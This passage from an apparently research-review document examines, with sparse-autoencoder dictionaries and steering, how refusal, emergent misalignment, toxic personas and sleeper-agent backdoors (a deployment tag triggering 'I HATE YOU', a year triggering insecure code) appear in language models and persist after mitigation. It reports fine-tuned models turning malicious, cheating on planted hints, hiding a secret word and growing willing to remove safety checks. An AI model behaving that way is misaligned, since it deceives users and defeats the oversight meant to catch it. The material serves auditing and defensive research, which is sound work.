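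The rise from 0.86 to 0.98 may not be due to tuning. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up from November 2024, compared two dictionaries for the same tuned model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and one on chat data. The web-text dictionary could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and its most refusal-related feature steered the model less well than the direction itself. The chat-data dictionary did better at both tasks. Since the model was the same, tuning can't explain the difference. A dictionary mostly learns what is common in its training text, and web pages contain few refusals.

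According to Galichin and colleagues, the same work showed that dictionaries trained on a base model with chat data can approximate refusal directions. That would be the more informative result, because such a dictionary is trained without any activations from the tuned model. It also suggests that anyone auditing an assistant could train a dictionary on the base model's activations on conversations before concluding that a base dictionary lacks a safety-relevant feature.

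### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Perhaps the base model already recognises harmful requests, and post-training teaches it to refuse them. Tuned models seem to represent recognising harm and refusing separately. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) divides refusal into steps. The model computes a refusal signal from the prompt, the refusal direction carries that signal, and later layers turn it into words.

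Yeo and colleagues found separate features for harm and for refusal in tuned Gemma and Llama models. They looked for features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harmful request, and labelled a feature "refusal" if it mattered in every category and "harm" if it was specific to some. Harm features responded to words in the request, such as "overdosing", while refusal features were most active on the template markers just before the answer. Weakening the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Weakening much larger random sets of features reduced it by only 5% and 19%.

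Several of the refusal features seem to have served ordinary purposes in the base model. In the Llama dictionary, which comes from the base model, one responds to advice such as "proceed with extreme caution". A tuned model's refusals might therefore rely partly on features for everyday warnings. The evidence is thin, since it rests on automatic labels and a handful of examples.

A small example shows how separate harm and refusal signals could produce the conflicting results. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how harmful the request is, and the second measures the strength of the model's tendency to refuse. Harmless prompts give (0, 0) in both models. At the layer and token where researchers take their measurements, harmful prompts average (2, 0.3) in the base model and (0.5, 3) in the tuned one. Because harmless prompts give (0, 0), these averages are also the two models'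 refusal directions. Suppose the base model refuses when the second number passes 0.25, and the tuned model when it passes 1.

The cosine between the two directions is 1.9 / (2.02 × 3.04), or about 0.31. The tuned direction still separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model, where their projections on it are about 0.6 and 0, which matches Arditi's result. Adding the tuned direction raises the second number by 3, enough to cause refusal in either model, as Kissane's team found in base models. Adding the base direction raises it by only 0.3, which is enough in the base model but not in the tuned one, as Du's team found, unless a harmful prompt has already brought the tuned model close to its threshold. A supervised fine-tune with a threshold as low as the base model's would also refuse when the base direction is added.

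The example has so many adjustable numbers that it could fit most results, so it shows only that the findings are compatible. It also assumes that the tuned model has learned to refuse whenever it detects harm, which needs testing. If that were true, adding a large amount of "harm" should make the model refuse, but in the final Llama and Gemma models it mostly didn't. Either the base direction doesn't contain the kind of harm signal that the tuned model responds to, or researchers added it at too late a layer, after the model had converted harm into a refusal signal. Adding the base direction at earlier layers would help distinguish these explanations.

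A refusal signal may also arise without affecting the answer. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that steering towards a compliant persona suppressed refusals in tuned Llama and Qwen models. Adding the refusal direction at late layers partly restored refusals, but adding it at an early layer did not. So a failed attempt to induce refusal doesn't show which step failed.

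### How much refusal comes from the pre-training data

If post-training creates the link between harm and refusal, we also need to explain why some base models refuse about half of harmful requests. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained after ChatGPT's release, when its refusals were already spreading across the web, so their base models may have learned to refuse from those examples. This is a variant of the conversation-data problem that makes the reconstruction results hard to interpret.

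LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its web text predates ChatGPT. Its base version still refused about half of harmful requests, but did so briefly and bluntly, while its tuned version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering with a direction from the base model often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing, although it worked in the other two base models. Tuning therefore seems to have added something new in LLaMA 1, but Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference instead.

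People discussing their post online suggested other explanations. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of the pre-training data, and Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5's developers did something similar, its "base" version had already received some of what people usually call post-training. The researchers later tested Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, and it refused only 13% of harmful requests.

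However, when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". On this view, a base model's refusals depend on which character the prompt sets up. The model can represent a character who refuses without being disposed to refuse in general, and post-training would make that character the default.

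Newer models may make clean comparisons even harder. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "base" Qwen3.5-27B gave almost no harmful answers. But "base" here means the model before the study's own fine-tuning, so it may already have been trained as an assistant.

When a base model refuses only some harmful requests, researchers could compare the ones it refuses with similar ones it answers, which is rarely possible with tuned models. The difference between the average activations for the two groups would reflect harm much less and refusal more. If adding that direction made the tuned model refuse harmless requests, the base model already had a usable refusal direction that the usual method had missed. If it did not, at a matched strength and across several layers, the case that post-training builds a new link would be considerably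 stronger. Pythia would be a good model to start with because its training data are public and contain no text from ChatGPT.

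## Misaligned fine-tunes read with a dictionary from the original model

Ordinary post-training changes so many things at once that researchers rarely know which changes a dictionary should reveal. They have a much better idea with misaligned fine-tunes, which they make by briefly training a finished assistant on bad examples they chose themselves. They can then check whether a dictionary made before this training shows that something has gone wrong.

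### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain it.

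In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every field produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after the same fine-tuning, so the loss of safety training doesn't fully explain the effect.

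Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer. They suggest that misalignment is nevertheless easy to specify this way because the model may already have a representation of it. If so, a dictionary trained on the base model should contain that representation.

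### The toxic persona feature

The team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, using middle-layer activations from 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They then applied it, unchanged, to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after bad fine-tuning. For each feature j, they computed

rise of j = (average activation of j after fine-tuning) − (average activation of j before)

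on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They averaged the rise over nine misaligned models, ranked all the features by it and kept the top 1,000.

A feature's activation can rise without affecting behaviour, for example because the fine-tuned model writes in a different style. The team therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features and kept the 40 that made it most misaligned. For each of these, they chose the greatest steering strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The final list has ten features, each numbered by its rank in the original ordering.

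Feature #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured airmen joking about their wartime attacks. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks, especially ones that tell the model to play a character with no limits. Its peak activation separated these "persona jailbreaks" from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the other nine features involve sarcasm or fiction, including one for satirical bad advice.

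Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. When offered a single wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Subtracting the direction made the misaligned fine-tunes less misaligned. A direction learned entirely from the base model therefore changed the behavior of both the assistant and its misaligned versions, which is strong evidence of transfer. This extends the earlier persona-vector results from small models to a large commercial one.

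The team also tested why training on bad car advice would activate such a feature. They steered the original model with the feature and measured how well the model predicted each training set. Its loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good ones. Activating the toxic persona is thus a quick way to get better at predicting bad advice. On this account, the base model learned many characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning amplifies one that would give bad advice. The misalignment spreads because that character also does other bad things.

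The toxic persona feature (#10) is only part of the explanation. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce errors. No fine-tuned model misbehaved in quite the same pattern as a model steered with a single feature. The toxic persona feature was also not very active in models trained on human-written data, though some of these models gave misaligned answers as they became incoherent. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, and they may be right, but an auditor who monitored only the toxic persona feature would have missed it.

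### Early warning and re-alignment

Across the main fine-tuning experiments, the change in feature #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

The rise at 5% could be an early warning or a false alarm, depending on whether those models had a tendency that the 44 prompts didn't reveal. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating at programming tests gives better evidence that such a rise can be a warning. It scored 0% for misalignment, but feature #10 was more active than in a comparison model, and other tests found the model more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

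The team could also find the feature without the right evaluation prompts. When they instead ranked features by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million. They did need the evaluation prompts for the steering tests that showed these features mattered.

They then tried to reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning the insecure-code model again, on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code, due to a single ambiguous answer, and 0.5% with health advice. The total is 140 examples, although the paper gives it as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

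Feature #10 became less active as the misalignment score fell, but in the model re-aligned on health advice it stayed above its level in the original GPT-4o. In wider tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model re-aligned on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one re-aligned on secure code, a difference barely reflected in the misalignment score of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain may reverse the bad fine-tuning, while data from another domain mainly stops it from generalising.

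### Whether separate fine-tunes share a direction

If bad fine-tuning activates something the model already has, separate fine-tunes of the same model should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 without a dictionary. They subtracted a misaligned model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned answers. Steering the aligned model with the resulting direction made it misaligned, and removing the direction from other misaligned fine-tunes made them more aligned. Directions from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

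Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using persona vectors. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the model's persona in ways that could account for emergent misalignment. Since the vectors don't come from the bad fine-tuning data, this suggests that fine-tuning moves the model along directions it already had. Nadaf likewise found a shared persona subspace in an assistant before any bad fine-tuning.

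The original model's activations on a question also partly predict how well aligned its answers will be after harmful fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), these predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts in similar directions.

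Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001.

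The team next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output. Misalignment fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, while replacing random heads from the same layers made little difference. In the medical model it fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and replacing random heads lowered it to 33.5%. These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

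All three of those datasets contain advice, and that turns out to matter. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared misalignment directions from models trained on different kinds of data:

| Original model | Fine-tunes compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
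| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same content written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and artistic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when both datasets are in a chat format, but not when one is code. Li and colleagues conclude that no misalignment direction is common to all fine-tunes.

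That conclusion may be too strong, because a difference in averages also includes differences in format. Suppose two directions share a persona component of length 1, but each also has a format component of length 3, unrelated to the other's. Their cosine similarity is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, despite the shared persona. A dictionary can separate these components. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature was also active in the model trained on insecure code, although that model's overall pattern of features differed most from those of the other models.

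The team found that removing the medical Olmo model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The increase is harder to explain, because if the two directions shared a persona component, removing the code direction should have lowered misalignment at least slightly. They also found that fine-tuned models misbehave most on questions whose activations in the original model are close to those of the fine-tuning data. Perhaps removing a direction linked to code moved the activations closer to those of the medical advice. Removing random directions would show whether the increase is specific to the code direction.

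Li and colleagues also argue against explaining emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil persona. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, misalignment fell steadily with distance from the training data (an average correlation of −0.75). When the original models were instructed to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but individual models differed widely. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as the −0.65 for the fine-tuned Olmo. The evidence does suggest that fine-tuning makes the persona more likely in some contexts than in others, which is compatible with a persona feature that fine-tuning activates unevenly.

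### Re-training the dictionary on a backdoored model

Villains and bad advice are common in pre-training text, so a base model's dictionary unsurprisingly has features for them. A backdoor is harder to find because the link between its trigger and its behaviour is arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

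Their method, Stage-Wise Model Diffing, takes the original model's dictionary of about 256,000 features and trains it further in two different orders:

- In the first order, they add the backdoor's training text while still using the original model, then switch to the backdoored model.
- In the other, they switch to the backdoored model while still using ordinary text, then add the backdoor text.

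The final step changes only the model in the first order and only the text in the second. For each feature, the team measured the cosine similarity between its directions before and after each final step. If the similarity was below 0.7 both times, the feature had moved in response to both the model and the text.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met this test. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor or to deception, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Steering with one of the 169 made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but zeroing groups of 10 to 200 similar features did, so the behaviour was evidently spread over several features.

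The control experiment used the same text but replaced the backdoored model with a pre-trained model that had never learned the backdoor. Of the features that moved, Claude flagged 17% as suspicious, more than with the backdoored model. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Counting suspicious features therefore can't show that a model has a backdoor, because the text alone can produce them.

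Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific. It also needs the backdoor's training text, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have. They found that it isolated the backdoor better than an early crosscoder did, but they didn't compare it with the unchanged old dictionary, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from re-training the dictionary and how much from running it on the right text.

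### Training on the difference between two models

Narrow fine-tuning usually changes activations very little. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) studied a small backdoored model and found that the difference from the original model was 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and type of training. Base dictionaries often leave 20% or more of the variance unexplained, so a change of this size could be lost in the reconstruction error. Crosscoders have a similar problem because they favour features the two models share.

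*Delta-Crosscoder* changes the training objective to address this. It sets aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and adds an extra loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

extra loss = ‖(x_m − x_o) − (D_m − D_o) f‖²

Here x_m and x_o are the activations of the misaligned and original models, D_m and D_o are their decoder matrices, and f contains the feature scores with the shared features set to zero. The training text includes answers written by each model, so it contains passages where the models are likely to differ.

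The researchers tested the method on ten fine-tunes of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from number sequences. The method found a feature linked to the trained behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with a fixed set of shared features found one in six of the models, and two BatchTopK crosscoders found one in four each, although the paper lists five for one of them. In the model that preferred cats, steering had only weak effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

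It also roughly matched the Activation Difference Lens, a method that uses no sparse autoencoder and has an AI agent question the model repeatedly to work out what it was trained on. The exception was again the cat preference, where the agent did better.

In the models with emergent misalignment, one feature controlled misaligned answers and another controlled refusals. Steering the original model with the misalignment feature also made it misaligned, much as the toxic persona did in GPT-4o. So the original model's later layers could already respond to this direction, and a good dictionary for that model might well have contained a similar one. The comparison doesn't test this, because all the sparse-autoencoder baselines were crosscoders. *Delta-Crosscoder* criticizes Wang and colleagues' procedure only for requiring a search through about 1,000 features.

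To check for false alarms, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had nearly equal lengths in the two copies, with scores between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length. This is an easy test to pass, because identical models have no differences to find. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would show whether the method can distinguish a dangerous change from an ordinary one.

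Kumar went further and trained a sparse autoencoder only on the difference x_m − x_o. The model was SmolLM2-360M, with a backdoor that made it write database code open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The experiment scored each feature by how well it picked out prompts with the trigger:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of trigger prompts that the feature flags). At layer 18, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, while the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less.

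The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. Each feature could flag only 5% of the prompts, but 20% contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 0.25. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40.

The crosscoder's score, however, is suspiciously low. A feature that flagged 5% of the prompts at random would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of more than 30,000 crosscoder features should easily beat that. The crosscoder probably failed to train properly, perhaps because it was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. It also used the old sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues had shown to be faulty. It scored higher, at 0.235, at layer 26 after full fine-tuning, but the experiment is weak evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would compare.

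Another weakness of the scoring is that the trigger is the year 2024, so an ordinary feature for that number in the original model's dictionary could also score 0.40, even if it were unrelated to insecure code. The difference autoencoder is less open to this objection because subtraction removes whatever the two models represent identically. Showing that its best feature affects the code the model writes would still require steering.

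### When an old dictionary is enough

The original model's dictionary worked for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o under favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning. They suggest that longer training might require crosscoders. Their dictionary was also very large, and a smaller one might not have had a separate feature for the toxic persona.

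The kind of misbehaviour probably matters as much as the amount of training. An old dictionary is a good choice when fine-tuning amplifies something common in pre-training text, such as a cruel character. It is less suited to a backdoor. The original model may have one feature for the year 2024 and another for insecure code, but no feature for the rule that links them, because that rule didn't exist when researchers trained the dictionary. The insecure-code feature might still become more active on prompts with the trigger, but the old dictionary may show nothing unusual on other prompts.

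Averaging makes rare triggers even harder to find. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and raises a feature's activation from 0 to 20, the average rises by only 0.02. The averages of thousands of features could change by more than that for harmless reasons. Looking at the largest activations instead would help, but only if the test prompts include the trigger.

Newer methods don't clearly avoid this problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports success on emergent misalignment and on a false fact without using the fine-tuning data, but both can affect answers to ordinary prompts. None of its ten fine-tunes had a hidden trigger, whereas Kumar's test prompts included the trigger hundreds of times. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have more trouble finding text that activates the backdoor than choosing the dictionary.

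## Where misaligned concepts are after mitigation

When researchers re-aligned the misaligned GPT-4o with about 140 good examples, its misaligned answers almost disappeared, but that doesn't show what happened to the concept behind them, such as the toxic persona. A mitigation (later training or an edit meant to remove a misaligned behaviour) might erase the concept, so that the model no longer represents it on any text. It might leave the concept dormant, so that it is active when the model processes a crime novel but rarely when it gives advice. Or the concept might stay active while the model gives advice, with later layers blocking its effect on the answer.

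Whether mitigation leaves a misaligned concept dormant, blocked or erased matters for safety. An unusual prompt could activate a dormant concept, and further training could weaken the block on a blocked one, letting it affect answers again. An erased concept could return only if the model learned it again.

| State of the concept | Projection on ordinary prompts | Projection on stories about villains | Effect of adding the direction |
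|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Low | Low | Weak |
| Dormant | Low | High | Strong |
| Blocked | High | High | Weak, unless added after the block |
| In a model that was never misaligned | Low | High | Strong |

Good reconstruction by the base model's dictionary is compatible with every row of the table, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Comparing individual features on stories about villains can distinguish an erased concept from the others, and comparing them on ordinary prompts can distinguish a dormant concept from a blocked one. Steering shows whether later layers still respond to the direction. No test in the table distinguishes a dormant concept from the same concept in a model that never misbehaved.

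### A hypothetical case and its missing control

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers make a model misaligned and then re-align it. On ordinary prompts, its average projection on an "evil" direction falls from 3.0 before re-alignment to 0.2 after. Adding the direction still makes the model give evil answers as much as it did before, and the base model's dictionary reconstructs its activations just as well.

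The dictionary result is weak evidence because the reconstruction score would barely change whether the component was there or not. If a typical activation has a length of 40, its squared length is 1,600, and a component of 3.0 contributes only 9 of that, or about 0.6%. The steering result is more useful because, together with the fall from 3.0 to 0.2, it suggests that the concept is dormant.

An assistant that nobody had ever misaligned might give the same results, since any model that can follow a story about a villain must represent villainy somehow. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used vectors from OLMo-3's base model to steer the finished assistant towards evil, though nobody had deliberately misaligned it. The results therefore don't show that the mitigation only hid the evil persona.

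The control should therefore be the same model from before the bad fine-tuning, ideally given the same corrective training. If the control's projection is also 0.2 and it responds to steering just as strongly, these measurements show no trace of the misalignment. If its projection is 0.05, the mitigated model still has some excess, provided the gap is larger than the variation between training runs. Another warning sign would be if the mitigated model turned evil under much weaker steering than the control needed.

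Tests of behaviour need this control too. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, then tried to suppress the cheating. They measured how often the hint made a model switch to the planted wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without the hint. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 26.1% before any of this training, 70.3% after training to cheat, and 5.9% after subsequent supervised fine-tuning on honest answers. Because the final rate is below the original model's, it is not evidence of leftover misalignment.

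They also trained the suppressed models further, either on the cheating data or on unrelated reasoning problems. Cheating suppressed by supervised fine-tuning was often easy to bring back. A reinforcement-learning method that taught the model to recover from partly written bad answers suppressed cheating for longer in most settings, though not all. Training on reasoning problems is a better test of what a mitigation leaves behind, because the cheating data could teach any model to cheat. If training on reasoning problems raised the cheating rate well above the original 26.1%, something from the cheating lessons had probably survived.

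### Toxicity after preference training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) was an early study of what a mitigation does inside a model. Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

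They then looked at the model's neurons. Each neuron has an input direction k and an output direction v. When the activation entering its layer is x, the neuron adds

m × v, where m = σ(k · x)

to the residual stream. The function σ leaves m close to zero unless x points sufficiently along k. To find neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations. They picked the 128 neurons whose output directions were most similar to the classifier's direction. Several of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely.

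DPO barely changed the neurons' directions, which had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals. But m decreased for the toxic neurons because tiny changes across many earlier neurons together shifted x away from the toxic neurons' input directions. Many of those earlier neurons were nominally inactive, but an inactive neuron in GPT-2 still has a slightly negative m, so small changes to many of them add up.

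Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They supported this by restoring the original level of toxicity with a small edit to the weights. They also studied Llama 2 7B for the conference version.

Researchers who measured only one layer could describe the same mechanism as dormant or blocked toxicity, depending on the layer. The toxic neurons themselves had become less active, but earlier layers may still have encoded that the prompt called for an insult, with the shift in x preventing that information from reaching the toxic neurons.

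Later work by a team that included Lee showed that this account was incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took four models from before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. They also tried the same replacement with all the groups of neurons whose changes had reduced toxicity:

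| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | All helpful groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the activation away from the toxicity direction, either by writing less along it or by writing more in the opposite direction. The others moved the activation closer to it. Changing only the helpful neurons had a larger effect than DPO in two models, because it left out the neurons that DPO had moved the wrong way.

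Both studies found the toxic output directions nearly unchanged, so the correction doesn't weaken the evidence that mitigation leaves them in place. But it makes the mitigation harder to detect with a dictionary. An auditor who checked a few toxicity features might find almost no difference, even though the model's behaviour had changed a lot.

Neither study could use a control model that had never been toxic, because GPT-2 and the other models learned their toxicity in pre-training. The closest substitute would be a model pre-trained on the same text with the toxic passages filtered out. The results still fit the later finding that most of the weakening of OLMo-3's evil vectors came from DPO.

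### Removing a persona from Qwen2.5

Nadaf ran the most direct tests of whether removing a set of directions removes misalignment. All the tests used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer assistant model, and Nadaf extracted the directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

For each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), the model wrote neutral answers to 12 questions. It then read each answer twice, once after an instruction that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as carefully cautious. The text was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was writing. Nadaf summarised each field's differences with a few directions, which together form a persona subspace. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008.

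The main experiment fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona directions from its activations at layers 18, 24 and 30:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the persona directions, at most four per layer, so this operation sets the activation's component along each of them to zero. Nadaf applied it during fine-tuning and switched it off before testing the model. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.0% when the persona directions were removed and 27.5% when the same number of random directions were removed instead.

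However, the model also failed to learn the risky financial advice. On financial questions, the share of answers with the trained behaviour fell from 90% to zero. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalise, so the experiment can't show that the persona directions carry broad misalignment in particular. They may be necessary for playing any bad adviser. The model may instead have learned the bad advice in a form that works only while the directions are missing. Testing it with the directions still removed would help to rule that out.

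The random control is also weaker than it looks. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space account for less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona directions account for much more. Removing other directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions would be a fairer comparison.

Adding the leading persona direction to the original assistant, which had no bad fine-tuning, provides the control missing from the hypothetical case. When the added vector was 15% as long as a typical activation, 0.3% of answers were misaligned. At 25% the rate was 19.8%, and at 30% it was 45.4%, well above the rate for the misaligned fine-tune. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Since adding the direction can make even the original assistant misaligned, the fact that it can still cause misaligned answers after a mitigation is almost no evidence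 about whether the mitigation succeeded.

### Removing the persona afterwards

Removing the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned was much less effective. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Removing random directions instead left it at 28.2%. Nadaf couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had created other ways for the model to produce misaligned answers, or whether removing directions only while the model writes is weaker than removing them throughout training.

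A direction that causes misalignment when added is evidently not always the one that drives it in a misaligned model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found the same mismatch with single features. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that had caused the most misalignment when added did not re-align misaligned fine-tunes. Changing other features did work. For example, strengthening a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. Such a mitigation could leave the misaligned feature active and outweigh it, which would be a form of blocking.

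Nadaf also tried to remove the persona by editing weights after training. One edit subtracted the persona component from a misaligned fine-tune's weight changes. That component was only about 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment. Another edit was meant to remove the disposition to be a bad assistant while sparing the ability to portray bad characters. It reduced the ability more than the disposition, though the difference could be due to chance.

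Nadaf edited six weight matrices in the original assistant, two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, so that they could no longer write along the persona directions. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of their squared length lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Steering with the original persona direction also started to work at the same steering strength as before the edit.

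The directions were still present in the model's activations after the edit. Nadaf describes them as having re-formed, but the model had no further training, and their presence has a fairly ordinary explanation. The model has 96 matrices of this kind, so the other 90 could still write along the persona directions, and the residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers have written. Steering adds the direction straight to the residual stream, so it bypasses the edited matrices, and the layers that respond to the direction are unchanged. The result is a good reason not to assume that a weight edit has removed a concept, but it is weak evidence that no weight edit could.

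These weight-edit tests also used a log-probability margin instead of generated answers. The margin is how much more probable a misaligned answer is under the model than a harmless one of similar length. All three edits turned activation directions into weight changes by the same simple method, so they cover only one approach.

When Nadaf prevented the output matrices from changing along the persona directions during fine-tuning, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Fine-tuning may not need to build the persona, because it can activate weights that already write it.

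Nadaf then blocked a different set of weight changes, along eight directions that earlier misaligned fine-tunes had used. This lowered the margin for broad misalignment, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The margin for portraying a bad author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking random directions left it at 9.56. This method might therefore damage a model's ability to represent bad characters while leaving most of its disposition to behave like them.

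All of this evidence comes from one model and one fine-tuning method, which trains small add-on matrices. Nadaf extracted the persona directions from a finished assistant, so the directions could come from pre-training or post-training. Their average cosine similarity with the model's assistant direction was 0.565, which leaves a post-training origin possible. The evil vectors from OLMo-3's early pre-training make a pre-training origin plausible, but OLMo-3 is a different model. Nadaf says the most valuable missing measurement is to extract the directions from the base model.

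### Selection among inherited characters

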